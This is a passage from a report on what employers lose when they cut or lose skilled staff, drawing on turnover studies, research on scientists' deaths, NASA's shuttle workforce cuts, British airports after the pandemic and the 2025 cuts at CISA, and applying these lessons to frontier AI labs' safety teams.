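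Researchers at the University of British Columbia found that several kinds of departure, including layoffs, led colleagues to resign. *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits* (2023) describes how they examined the records of about a million employees of a large retailer, including why each person had left. The data covered 1,620 stores, according to the Academy of Management (2023). The researchers also had performance records, and one of them told Fortune (2023) that departures affected high performers more than low performers, because good employees saw other good employees leave and concluded that there were better jobs elsewhere.

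Shop workers are very different from alignment researchers, but this mechanism could be stronger at a lab. Safety researchers at different labs often know one another's work, so when one leaves for a rival, others can easily follow. A cut to the safety team might also convince those who remain that the lab no longer takes their work seriously.

The job market would affect when people left. Many employees are afraid to resign in a recession, but Trevor expected some of them to leave later, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Downsized, but still in the game*. In the university's *Taking a bullet for the team*, he said he expected the best employees to find new jobs even in a downturn. If the whole AI industry were in a slump, a lab might therefore see few resignations at first and conclude that the layoff had gone well. It would then lose people when rivals began hiring again,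 just as it wanted to rebuild.

### What reduces the resignations

Some companies in Trevor and Nyberg's data lost far fewer people than others, and two kinds of personnel practice seemed to help. One kind gives employees more to lose by leaving, and includes company pensions, sabbaticals, on-site child care and flexible hours. The other gives them a way to challenge unfair treatment, such as a confidential hotline, a formal grievance process or an ombudsman (an official who handles complaints independently of managers).

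The typical company that made layoffs dismissed 2% of its staff. *Study Shows Ombuds Mitigate Hidden Costs of Downsizing* (2009) reports that after a layoff of that size, turnover at companies that made heavy use of either kind of practice rose by less than a quarter as much as at companies that made little use of them. Companies that offer these practices may also be better employers in other ways, so a lab that set up a hotline a month before a layoff shouldn't expect the full benefit.

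Helping employees develop their careers had the opposite effect. Trevor told SHRM that such programmes make people more aware of outside jobs and more attractive to other employers. AI labs do something similar when they let safety researchers publish and speak at conferences. This probably helps the labs recruit them, but it also shows other labs who is worth hiring.

Fairness also appears to matter for keeping more specialised staff. Spreitzer and Mishra (2002), in *To stay or go*, studied aerospace employees who had kept their jobs through a round of layoffs. Those who trusted management and thought the layoffs had been fair felt more attached to the company, as did those who felt they had some control over their work. The more attached employees were less likely to resign in the following year.

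Some employers have tried to make it easier to rehire people they lay off. In the 2001 downturn, the broker Charles Schwab promised $7,500 to any laid-off employee it rehired within 18 months. A similar offer would suit an AI lab that expected a short downturn, though the payment would have to be far larger for an AI specialist.

Rehiring laid-off staff may not fully restore what the employer had, because people tend to resign more often after a layoff. The Wisconsin School of Business describes research that compared how often people resigned before and after their first layoff. They were 56% more likely to resign from any later job, and 65% more likely to resign from the job right after the layoff. Because the research compared people with their own earlier behaviour, the result isn't simply due to restless employees being laid off more often. However, most people's next job is with a new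 employer, and some of them probably took whatever they could find and left when something better came up. People who return to work they liked might stay longer.

### Texas drilling crews

If losing skilled people is expensive, employers who understand this should try to keep them. Oil drilling is a good place to check, because the oil price rises and falls so often that drilling companies must repeatedly decide whether to keep their crews working. In *Resource Idling and Capability Erosion*, Ross, Li and colleagues (2023) studied these decisions among Texas drilling contractors, using records from 1999 to 2018 that covered more than 100 firms and 800 rigs.

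Idling a rig means parking it and standing down its crew. This saves money immediately, but the equipment deteriorates and the crew may find other work. Ross explains that rigs usually run around the clock and need experienced people, who are hard to find when drilling picks up again.

Uncertainty makes firms slow to take steps that are hard to reverse, as the previous section explained. Ross and colleagues added lost skill to the reasons a step can be hard to reverse. They reasoned that if managers expect idle crews to lose ability, uncertainty about demand should make them especially reluctant to idle rigs where skill matters most. They found that firms tended to keep rigs running when demand was uncertain, and that this tendency was stronger among the most capable firms and those that relied more on people than on equipment. Firms with larger and more complex operations were also more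 likely to keep their staff, because replacing or training them would have taken a lot of effort and money.

This evidence mainly shows that managers acted as if they would lose skill by idling rigs. It doesn't measure how much skill they lost. Ross's summary of the research gives no figure for how much slower or more expensive drilling became after a rig had stood idle. The managers could have overestimated the loss. They might also have been worried about the ordinary cost of finding and training a new crew, which would lead to the same behaviour even if returning crews were as good as ever.

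Still, the managers were risking their firms' own money, and many had been through several price cycles. Managers at frontier labs have no such experience, because no lab has yet been through a downturn and a recovery. They would also have less reason to be careful about cutting safety staff, because a lab without evaluators can still sell its models, while a drilling company without a crew loses income as soon as customers return.

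Ross thinks that losing staff may hurt firms even more in knowledge-intensive industries such as pharmaceuticals, engineering and technology. That is a reasonable guess, but it can't be tested with the Texas data. He also points to British airports, which laid off staff during the pandemic and then could not cope when travellers returned, even though there were fewer of them than before. Pilots who had been away for only a few months had to retrain in simulators. The airports clearly lacked skilled staff when work returned, but they had made cuts because almost all their work had stopped, which would not happen to a safety team.

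### Hiring and training through the Great Recession

Kim and Ployhart's *The effects of staffing and training on firm productivity and profit growth* (2014) covers the years around the recession of 2008 and 2009. It uses more than 12 years of profit data from 359 firms and compares them by how selectively they hired and how much they trained their employees.

Firms that trained more and hired more selectively had more productive employees and faster profit growth. Training mattered more before the recession, and selective hiring mattered more in the recovery. Kim and Ployhart argue that training mostly teaches skills specific to one firm, while selective hiring brings in people with general abilities who can adapt when conditions change.

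Kim and Ployhart's study suggests that the quality of a firm's staff when a recession ends affects how fast the firm recovers. They took earlier profits into account, which reduces the selection problem, but careful hiring may still be a sign of good management in general. The study did not measure layoffs, so it provides little evidence about what a firm loses when it dismisses people.

For a lab's safety staff, the finding suggests that researchers with broad ability would be valuable in a recovery, because they could move to urgent problems as models change. But they could also move easily to another employer.

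### What averages miss about a small team

Almost all these studies treat a company as a single unit, so they could miss heavy losses among safety staff, who are a small part of a lab. If a lab had 5,000 employees, 100 of whom worked on safety, and half the safety staff resigned, the lab's overall turnover would rise by just one percentage point.

The cuts in these studies were also small compared with what can happen to a single team. The typical layoff in Trevor and Nyberg's data was 2% of the workforce, whereas a team of 20 loses 5% if one person is cut, and a lab may close the whole team. The data don't show how resignation rates change after cuts that large, so the figures in the table should not be applied to them.

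People in a large workforce can often cover for one another, as when a retailer loses one of 50 cashiers and the other 49 do the work. Losing the only person who understands a lab's monitoring system could matter more than losing ten others, but a turnover rate gives every departure the same weight.

The average from company-level studies could overstate or understate the harm to a small team. The team may suffer much more than the company as a whole because there is nobody to take over the work, or less if the lab protects its few essential people and cuts only routine jobs. Company-level studies cannot show which is more likely. Research that follows the colleagues of individual experts after they leave comes closer.

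## What happens when a research group loses its experts

Economists have avoided the selection problem by studying groups that lost people for reasons unrelated to the employer's finances. Most of this research is on sudden deaths, and one study is on a political purge. If colleagues produce less after a scientist dies in an accident, a failing employer is unlikely to be the cause.

The studies of deaths match each affected person or firm with a similar one that lost nobody, and compare how the two changed. Suppose researchers who lose a colleague go from ten papers a year to nine, while the matched researchers go from ten to ten and a half. The estimated effect is a loss of one and a half papers a year, because the first group would presumably have reached ten and a half too without the death.

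### Expelled scientists and bombed buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government expelled Jewish and politically unwanted scientists from German universities. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed many of the universities' buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used both events to compare the effects of losing scientists with the effects of losing facilities.

Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its facilities lowered it by 0.05. If output follows a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists, or to about the 48th after losing the facilities.

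Both drops were modest, but the effect of the expulsions persisted in the long run, while that of the bombing faded. Waldinger found that losing leading scientists was especially damaging because they attract other successful scientists. A department without them could still fill its posts, but not with people as good. A lab that added up only search fees and signing payments would miss this decline in quality.

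The comparison may understate how hard some equipment is to replace. In *The returns to physical capital*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) accept only that universities can easily replace basic, generic equipment, since suppliers sell it on the open market. A lab can rent chips again, but it can't buy a replacement for a monitoring system that its former staff built around its own agents.

### When a leading scientist dies

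*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still doing research. Their average age was 57. The study followed 5,267 of their coauthors at American medical schools and compared them with coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. It matched the two groups of coauthors on career stage, past output and how much they had worked with the eminent scientist.

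After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8%, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. The fall was about 5% when papers written with the star were excluded. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years, and the coauthors' output never recovered.

The average star had 47 of these coauthors, so a 5% to 8% fall in their output roughly equals the normal output of two and a half to four of them. Only about 12% worked at the star's own institution, so other employers bore most of the loss.

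Azoulay and colleagues then tested three explanations. The percentages in the last row follow from their estimates.

| Explanation | Who should lose most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint projects lacked the star's skills | Close and recent collaborators | They lost slightly more, but chance could explain the difference |
| The star had helped coauthors get grants and contacts | Former trainees, and coauthors of well-connected stars | No clear difference |
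| The star had supplied ideas | Coauthors on similar topics, and coauthors of the most cited stars | About 17% against 6% by topic; about 11% against 3% by the star's citations |

The average coauthor had not published with the star for nine years, so interrupted projects are also unlikely to explain much of the decline. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, but they call their case circumstantial. The difference by citations is only weakly significant, and they could not rule out that stars had influenced journal editors on their coauthors' behalf.

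This result applies to the few people who set a team's direction. Azoulay and colleagues expected the death of an ordinary coauthor to do less harm, so a lab that loses an average evaluator should not expect this kind of decline. The harm was greater for less experienced coauthors and disappeared among those more than 25 years into their careers. Alignment research is a young field, so few of its researchers have been in it for long.

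The delay could also mislead a lab about the effects of a layoff. A year later, the remaining researchers might be publishing as much as before because they are still working through ideas they got from the people who left. Part of the delay in medicine probably came from research grants that last three to five years. AI labs don't depend on such grants, so their output might decline sooner.

### Knowledge that belongs to a team

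Experts have individual knowledge, such as how to write a detector for reward hacking, that is useful with any colleagues. They also have team-specific knowledge, which is useful only with particular people. For example, two evaluators who have run 30 tests together know how to divide the work and when to take each other's doubts seriously. If one leaves, this knowledge is no longer useful to either of them.

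Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, measured the value of such capital among American inventors. They used patent and tax records to identify 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, and matched each to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications. They then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the matched group.

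Eight years after an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower. Each death affected three co-inventors on average. If they were about equally productive, their combined loss was 45% of one inventor's output, on top of the output of the person who had died.

The decline could have come from general disruption at the company, so Jaravel and colleagues also looked at people who had worked for the same employer as the dead inventor but never invented anything with them, and at people who knew the inventor only through a shared co-inventor. The results for these two groups could not account for the decline. The decline was larger among pairs who had worked together more, and it came mainly from the patents they would have produced together.

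Jaravel and colleagues also asked why some partnerships are so valuable. They found more evidence that partners learn to work together over several projects than that they suit each other from the start. A lab therefore couldn't rebuild a lost team just by choosing compatible people. The new team would also need time and shared projects, and the lab should include both in the replacement cost.

Safety work often succeeds by preventing something, which makes patents a poor stand-in for it and heart treatment a closer one. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* uses American insurance claims to measure how much the doctor performing a heart procedure had worked with the doctors who cared for the patient afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10% to 14%. All these doctors were qualified, so a hospital that checked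 only individual credentials would have missed the difference.

Individual knowledge matters too. In *Lost Knowledge and New Products*, Akerman and Holzheu (2026) used Swedish records to identify the products workers had dealt with at previous employers. When a worker with average experience of a product died, the firm's chance of starting to sell that product fell by about 0.7 percentage points, or 27% of the usual rate. Such a loss is easy to overlook because the firm can carry on with its existing work. Similarly, a lab might still run its old tests but have nobody who could design one for a new danger.

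The distinction affects which cuts a lab can reverse. When a lab splits a safety team among product groups, it keeps each member's individual knowledge, but the members can no longer use what they know about working together. When it dismisses a whole team and later rehires one member, it regains that person's individual knowledge and little else. Rehiring several former colleagues together would restore more.

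When a research group loses its experts, another employer may hire them together. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that inventors who depended on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive, so the new employer benefited from the team's knowledge.

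### The cost of finding a substitute

A firm that could hire an equally good replacement at no cost would have no reason to pay its remaining workers more after a colleague's death. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) tests this at German firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. It compares about 34,000 firms where a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody died that year.

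The remaining full-time workers earned 0.7% more in the year after the death and became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, the firm paid the dead worker's colleagues a total of €4,241 extra, about 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. Firms hired an average of 0.4 extra workers in the first year, and their headcount didn't recover until the third.

Jäger and colleagues worked out the replacement cost from these reactions. A firm should be willing to pay to keep its workers up to the point where retaining one more costs as much as hiring one. Each remaining worker received €534 extra over five years and stayed 0.022 years longer. The firms therefore paid about €24,300, roughly a year's salary, for each extra year of work.

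A fuller model gave a replacement cost between 65% and 278% of annual salary. The lowest figure allows for the possibility that colleagues earned more partly because they worked longer hours. Surveys of firms' spending on hiring and training usually give a figure of about one month's pay. Jäger and colleagues suggest that these surveys leave out the time a new worker takes to learn how the firm works and the time the firm takes to find out whether the worker is a good match.

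If replacing the ordinary office worker in the earlier example cost 65% of a year's pay, the break-even length would rise from about four months to nearly ten. At 278%, it would rise to almost three years.

The range is wide because it depends on assumptions the data can't settle. One alternative assumption about how much competition the firms face gives a replacement cost of 440%. The typical worker who died was also very different from an AI researcher. He was 46, had completed an apprenticeship and earned about €32,000. The study supports the general point that replacing people costs much more than the hiring budget shows, but it doesn't give a percentage that a lab can rely on.

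Losing a worker seems to cost a firm more when the worker is specialised, although the evidence is mixed. The model's cost estimates were about twice as high where the local labour market had relatively few workers in the dead person's occupation, but the underlying differences in pay were not statistically significant. When a manager or a highly skilled specialist died, workers in other occupations at the firm tended to earn less afterwards. This suggests they became less productive without that colleague, much as the medical researchers did without their star.

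High unemployment did not make the dead workers easier to replace. Their colleagues' pay rose, if anything, by more where unemployment was higher. One explanation is that a firm with many applicants has to work harder to find the right one. A lab that expects an industry-wide slump to make rehiring easy could therefore be disappointed, particularly if it no longer employs anyone who can judge the applicants.

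### Room for newcomers

A leading scientist can also hold a field back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined this possibility by following the research topics of 452 eminent scientists who died early and comparing them with similar topics whose leading scientists were still alive.

Collaborators published much less on these topics after the death, but other scientists published more. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), a blog post about an early version of the research, reports an average increase of 8%. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from scientists new to the field. The economists concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. Even after the death, newcomers mostly entered fields where the star's former allies were less able to keep them out.

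This is consistent with the earlier finding about coauthors. The people closest to the star lost a source of ideas, while people with different ideas found it easier to have them considered. Something similar could happen in alignment research, where researchers disagree about which approaches will work. If a team had spent years on its leader's favourite method, the leader's departure might free the others to try something better.

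But universities and public funders kept paying the scientists who moved into these fields. A lab that dismisses a team leader to save money and then freezes hiring has no newcomers to benefit from. Security and monitoring also benefit less from a change of direction, because someone has to do that work every day while the new ideas develop.

### How closely a safety team fits

Safety teams resemble the groups in these studies in size and specialisation. The German firms had 14 employees on average, and the inventors worked in small circles of collaborators. The local labour market is harder to judge. The German study considered a market well supplied with workers in an occupation if that occupation was concentrated there, and by that measure San Francisco would be a good place to hire alignment researchers. But the field is so small that a lab could still have trouble finding someone who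 knew a particular kind of test.

A layoff should do less damage than a death, because dismissed researchers can write handover notes, answer former colleagues' questions and perhaps return. They may also continue their research elsewhere and publish it. If they do, their old lab can use the results and the public loses less. Publication elsewhere helps most with general methods, because work that depends on a lab's unreleased models or internal records stops when the researcher loses access to them.

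Losing an expert can hurt colleagues even if the expert isn't permanently lost to society. *Filling the Gap* cites research finding that productivity fell when a collaborator was refused a visa, as it did when one died. Many of the scientists expelled from Germany continued their careers abroad, but their old departments still did worse in the long run. Those departments could not rehire them while the Nazis held power, whereas a lab could make its former staff an offer as soon as it had the money.

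In other ways a layoff could be worse. Firms usually lose only one person at a time to death, and the study of German firms excluded firms with several deaths in a year. A lab may dismiss many people at once, and others may resign in response. But a lab can choose whom to keep, whereas deaths are random.

That choice is harder if team-specific knowledge matters. Following RAND's advice to keep every skill group represented would preserve the widest range of individual knowledge, but a lab that kept one person from each of ten safety projects would have ten experts who had never worked together. Keeping five pairs of close colleagues would cover fewer skills but preserve more of what they had learned as teams. A lab that expected to rehire soon might keep pairs for work that depends on shared judgement, such as interpreting ambiguous test results, and single specialists for work that a newcomer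 could learn from one person.

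## Safety-critical employers that cut staff and then needed them

Statistical studies can estimate what a group loses when its experts leave, but they seldom explain why managers thought they could do without those experts. Official investigators can often find out, because they read internal memos and question the decision-makers. The fullest such record is about the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that NASA first flew in 1981.

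### NASA's shuttle workforce

NASA was short of money in the 1990s but did not want to give up any major programme. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the agency's budget lost 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, while the shuttle's lost about 40%. The shuttle's budget shrank more because the White House made NASA cover cost overruns on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. Keeping the shuttle flying took a large permanent workforce, so cutting staff became the main way to save money.

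| | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2002 | Change, 1993 to 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA civil servants | 3,781 | 2,959 | 2,195 | 1,777 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 22,387 | 17,281 | 16,291 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 25,346 | 19,476 | 18,068 | 17,462 | −42% |

Some of the early pressure came from critics who thought NASA had too many people working on safety. The agency had added layers of inspection after the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. By 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, these critics thought it had overreacted.

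NASA as a whole shrank mostly without layoffs. It paid people to leave, encouraged early retirement and froze hiring for most of the 1990s. In 1996 it also began handing most of the work of preparing shuttles for launch to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. This let NASA withdraw many of its own engineers and inspectors.

The contract saved less than NASA had hoped. Its supporters had predicted savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. By one estimate, it saved a little over $1 billion in its first six years, about $170 million a year. One reason was that a NASA centre in Alabama and its contractors successfully resisted joining the arrangement.

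### The reviews that approved the cuts

NASA did ask whether it could safely cut so many people. In 1994 an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration, reviewed the first round of cuts, which had helped lower the shuttle's operating costs by 21%. It concluded that NASA had mainly become more efficient and that the cuts had not significantly affected what the programme could do.

An internal review then concluded in early 1995 that the programme could lose another 5,900 people without compromising safety. NASA made those cuts in 1996 and 1997. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes them as just under 13% of the workforce, but by its own figures they were about 23% of the 1995 staff.

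An advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early years, went further that spring. It called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less oversight by NASA, including a smaller safety organisation.

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent group of experts, disagreed, warning that calling the shuttle mature suggested a complacency that could lead to serious accidents. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, the shuttle's launch site, wrote to President Clinton that NASA's engineers and the contractor's checked each other's work, and that the plan would save money by removing that second check.

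Yet even people who had opposed the cuts could not see the damage soon afterwards. When the same safety panel reviewed the new contract in November 1996, it found that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team of reviewers reported that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

The 1994 review may still have been right about the cuts it examined. The roughly 7,000 posts that NASA and its contractors cut between 1991 and 1994 could have included much duplicated work, leaving far less to spare when NASA cut the next 5,900. If so, the success of the first round was poor evidence that a second would be safe. A lab that had cut its safety staff once without trouble could likewise wrongly conclude that it was safe to cut more.

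### What auditors found in 2000

In March 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified to the Senate about the results. *Space Shuttle* (Li, 2000) drew on several studies by NASA and its advisers. NASA had identified 87 critical areas of work at Kennedy, and in 30 of them it had only one fully qualified person, including the electrical systems of the booster rockets and the external fuel tank.

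NASA also misjudged which work it could give up. It expected the contractor to take over its mandatory inspections, but after many of its inspectors had left, it decided that it still had to do a substantial number itself. During an investigation of the shuttle's wiring, people with no wiring experience carried out critical inspections because there were too few skilled staff.

The NASA workers who remained after the cuts were overworked. They gave up more of their leave, missed required training, worked more paid overtime and visited counsellors more often. A NASA study reported that stress was making it harder for people to concentrate and make decisions, which is especially worrying when their job is to notice faults.

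The workforce had also aged. In the office that ran human spaceflight, workers over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by more than two to one. Six years earlier, the under-30s had been the larger group. The hiring freeze had probably contributed by keeping out recruits. Li warned that this gave experienced staff fewer chances to train their successors.

All this happened while shuttle flights fell from eight in the 1997 fiscal year to four in each of the next two. But NASA planned nine flights for 2001 to assemble the space station. NASA had also cut staff because it assumed another vehicle would soon replace the shuttle, but it now expected to fly the shuttle until at least 2012. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2000) reports that the head of NASA's spaceflight office thought the cuts had created significant safety risks.

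A lab that cut its evaluators because it expected to train fewer models could misjudge its workload in the same way.

### Rebuilding the shuttle workforce

NASA stopped the cuts in December 1999 and began hiring. It planned to add the equivalent of 95 full-time staff in the 2000 financial year and asked for money for another 278 in 2001. A year later, *Space Shuttle Safety* (Li, 2001) gave a lower figure, a planned increase of more than 200 through 2002. By July 2001, NASA had brought 191 new employees and 33 people from other parts of the agency into the shuttle programme.

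The number of civil servants on the programme nevertheless hardly changed, going from 1,777 in 1999 to 1,786 in 2000 and 1,759 in 2001. If the figures are comparable, more than 200 people must have left while the 224 new people were arriving. NASA was replacing departing staff, many of whom were probably more experienced than the recruits, and had not begun to reverse the earlier losses.

New engineers could take two years or more to train. GAO noted that recruits at first add to the work of existing staff, who have to teach them, so NASA had to take time from people who were already exhausted and preparing for more flights. In September 2001, nearly two years after the reversal, some critical areas still lacked staff.

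This is good evidence that an employer can cut skilled people, need them again and be unable to replace them quickly. It doesn't show whether the cuts lost money overall, because the auditors didn't compare the cost of rebuilding with the salaries NASA saved.

The shortage covered 26 kinds of skill, including software, electrical engineering and safety engineering. NASA expected software engineers to be particularly hard to attract and keep. A frontier lab could pay much more than a government agency, so it might fill its posts sooner, but the extra money would do less to shorten the time recruits need to learn the lab's own systems.

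### What the Columbia investigators said about the cuts

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It did not name the staff cuts as the cause. When it asked whether tight budgets had threatened safety, it said there was "no straightforward answer".

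The board nevertheless criticized the cuts severely, writing that years of workforce reductions and outsourcing had removed layers of experience that once made safety oversight possible. It wrote that "when pressed for cost reduction, NASA attacked its own safety system". The board called it faulty to assume, as NASA had, that cutting safety staff would not reduce safety because contractors would take on more responsibility. It also found one person holding at least three safety positions at once.

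The board also thought the cuts had changed how the remaining staff behaved. Managers kept saying that safety came first, but employees could see them cutting safety jobs and pushing to meet launch dates. The board concluded that employees had taken efficiency to be the stronger message.

Other findings make it doubtful that more staff alone would have saved Columbia. Engineers noticed the foam strike the day after launch, and the team that studied it had the right expertise. The team wanted pictures of the damage, but managers had already decided that the foam was not a danger and did not authorise them. The safety staff said very little at the key meetings, partly because, according to the accident investigation board, they depended on the shuttle programme for money. NASA had also ignored warnings before Challenger, years before the cuts of the 1990s, although it had reduced its safety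 staff before that accident too.

The shuttle was dangerous even when fully staffed. In 1989 a congressional research office estimated that 97% to 99% of flights would succeed. At a 98% success rate, NASA would have had about a 17% chance of completing the 87 flights between the two accidents without losing a shuttle. A second loss was likely at some point with or without the cuts, although better oversight might have prevented this one.

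The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for costs or schedules. Similarly, a frontier lab that keeps its evaluators on the payroll also needs to give them the authority to delay a release and ensure that managers listen when they report a problem.

### British airports after the pandemic

British airports and airlines went through a much sharper downturn. Heathrow, the country's busiest airport, handled about 81 million passengers in 2019 and 22 million in 2020. In April 2020 British Airways announced plans to cut up to 12,000 of its 42,000 jobs, and about 10,000 people eventually left. Airports and the companies that load bags and prepare aircraft cut thousands more jobs.

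The government was paying 80% of the wages of workers who had no work to do, up to £2,500 a month. Employers still made cuts, partly because nobody knew in the spring of 2020 how long the pandemic or the support would last. The scheme was extended several times and ran until September 2021.

Passengers returned quickly once Britain lifted its last travel restrictions in March 2022. Heathrow had started recruiting the previous November and expected its security staff to be back to pre-pandemic numbers by the end of July. But it estimated that the baggage and ground-handling companies had only about 70% of their former staff, while passenger numbers had recovered to more than 80% of their earlier level.

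Vetting slowed recruitment. Recruits for secure areas had to account for their previous five years and often needed a counter-terrorism check. The government said this check took less than three weeks on average in spring 2022, but collecting references from former employers could extend the whole process to about three months. Ministers eventually let recruits begin some training before their checks were complete, and let employers use tax records to confirm where recruits had worked.

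In July, Heathrow capped departing passengers at 100,000 a day, about 4,000 fewer than airlines had seats for, and told airlines to stop selling summer tickets. The cap lasted until the end of October. Gatwick, London's second airport, cut its schedule to 825 flights a day in July and 850 in August. Heathrow's own recruitment could not solve the problem, because even with enough security guards, planes can't leave without people to load them.

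Some employers did more to keep their staff. Ryanair, an Irish budget airline with many flights from Britain, persuaded pilots and cabin crew to accept temporary pay cuts and kept most of them. In the summer of 2022 it flew about 15% more than before the pandemic. This fits the case for keeping staff through a downturn, but Ryanair also had plenty of cash and flew short routes, which recovered before long-distance ones.

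The airports' experience is strong evidence that employers can lack skilled staff when work returns, even when much of the work takes only weeks to learn. Alignment researchers take longer to replace, but an airport that has to cancel flights or a drilling company without a crew has a stronger financial reason to hire than a lab that is short of evaluators.

### American agencies in 2025

In February 2025 the US government dismissed large numbers of federal employees to shrink the civil service. They included staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. News reports put the number dismissed there at up to 350 of the agency's roughly 2,000 federal employees, while the Department of Energy said it was fewer than 50.

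The government had targeted probationary employees, who were new to their jobs and had fewer legal protections. Their status made them easy to dismiss but had little to do with how much the agency needed them. Some worked at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads.

Officials reversed most of the dismissals within about a day. According to news reports, all but 28 people could return, but the agency had trouble reaching some of them because it had already cut off their work email. The recall worked because it happened before the employees had found other jobs and while their knowledge was still current. The agency probably lost some of their trust, but it avoided a long search for replacements.

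The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and essential services from hackers, has recovered much more slowly. MeriTalk gives its latest reported workforce as 2,389, down 28% from about 3,300 in January 2025, though many reports describe the fall as a third. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reports that more than a dozen senior leaders had left by June.

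Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) attributes CISA's staff losses to buyouts and budget cuts. Cybersecurity Dive traces the cuts to the administration's hostility to CISA's work on election security. The case is therefore better evidence of what could happen at a lab whose leaders had stopped believing in its safety team than at an employer that cut reluctantly to save money.

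CISA needed people again within months:

- **November 2025:** The agency had changed course and made hiring a priority, according to IT Brew's *CISA to prioritize new hires in 2026* (2025).
- **March 2026:** Its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire more than 300 people.
- **June 2026:** The secretary of homeland security promised to refill about 600 posts. He expected the rebuilding to take about a year, possibly longer, from the day the Senate confirmed a new director.
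- **September 2026:** About 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, as Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, reports.
- **November 2026:** The White House still had no nominee for director, according to Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*.

Ten months after CISA turned back to hiring, the 250 recruits had not started work. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, describes them as a way to rebuild core teams, but they would replace only about 27% of the people the agency had lost. Meanwhile, the administration was asking Congress for a budget that would eliminate another 766 full-time jobs according to Axios, or nearly 900 according to MeriTalk. The proposed cuts might well make specialists with other offers hesitate to join.

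CISA resembles a lab's safety staff in that its workload did not fall with its budget. In August 2026 federal agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated tools against essential services. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and local officials had told a senator they were getting slower responses and less support. CISA also lost David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware attacks, and headcount figures don't show how much a loss like that matters.

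Most of this evidence comes from the press and critics of the administration. Democratic members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to examine how the cuts affected CISA's work, but in August it had not decided whether to do so. Nobody has shown that the cuts let a particular attack succeed.

### Assessing a cut before making it

Britain requires nuclear operators to examine staff cuts in advance. Condition 36 of the standard licence that every nuclear site operator needs requires the operator to keep enough people and money to run the site safely, and to control any change in its organisation or resources that might affect safety. Regulators introduced it around 2000, after staff cuts and outsourcing at several nuclear sites worried them. At Dounreay in Scotland, for example, inspectors concluded in 1998 that reorganisation had badly weakened the operator's management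 and technical skills.

In practice, an operator that wants to cut posts goes through several steps:

1. It keeps a record, called a nuclear baseline, of the posts and skills the site needs to operate safely.
2. It grades the proposed cut by how much harm could result if managers had planned it badly or carried it out badly.
3. It explains in writing what the departing people do, who will take over each task and what training those people need first.
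4. For more serious changes, it gets an independent review and may have to send the case to the Office for Nuclear Regulation.
5. It makes the change, often in stages, and checks whether the assumptions were correct.

The regulator can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs the regulator's consent to resume. Under such a rule, managers at Kennedy would have had to establish, before the inspectors left, who would carry out the inspections. They would also have had to explain how they would cover 30 critical areas with one qualified person each.

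A written assessment can still be wrong, as NASA's was in 1995 when it supported cutting 5,900 people. The main difference is that an outside regulator can stop a British operator from cutting staff, whereas NASA's safety panel could only advise. Condition 36 also can't prevent people from resigning, though an operator can use the baseline to see which resignations would hurt most. No study compares accident rates with and without the rule, so its benefits are plausible but unmeasured.

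A frontier lab could adopt the same procedure voluntarily. Its baseline might list who can investigate a suspected theft of model weights, who can interpret ambiguous test results and who understands each monitoring system. The executives who wrote the rule could waive it when money ran short, but the lab could reduce that risk by requiring its board of directors to approve any exception.

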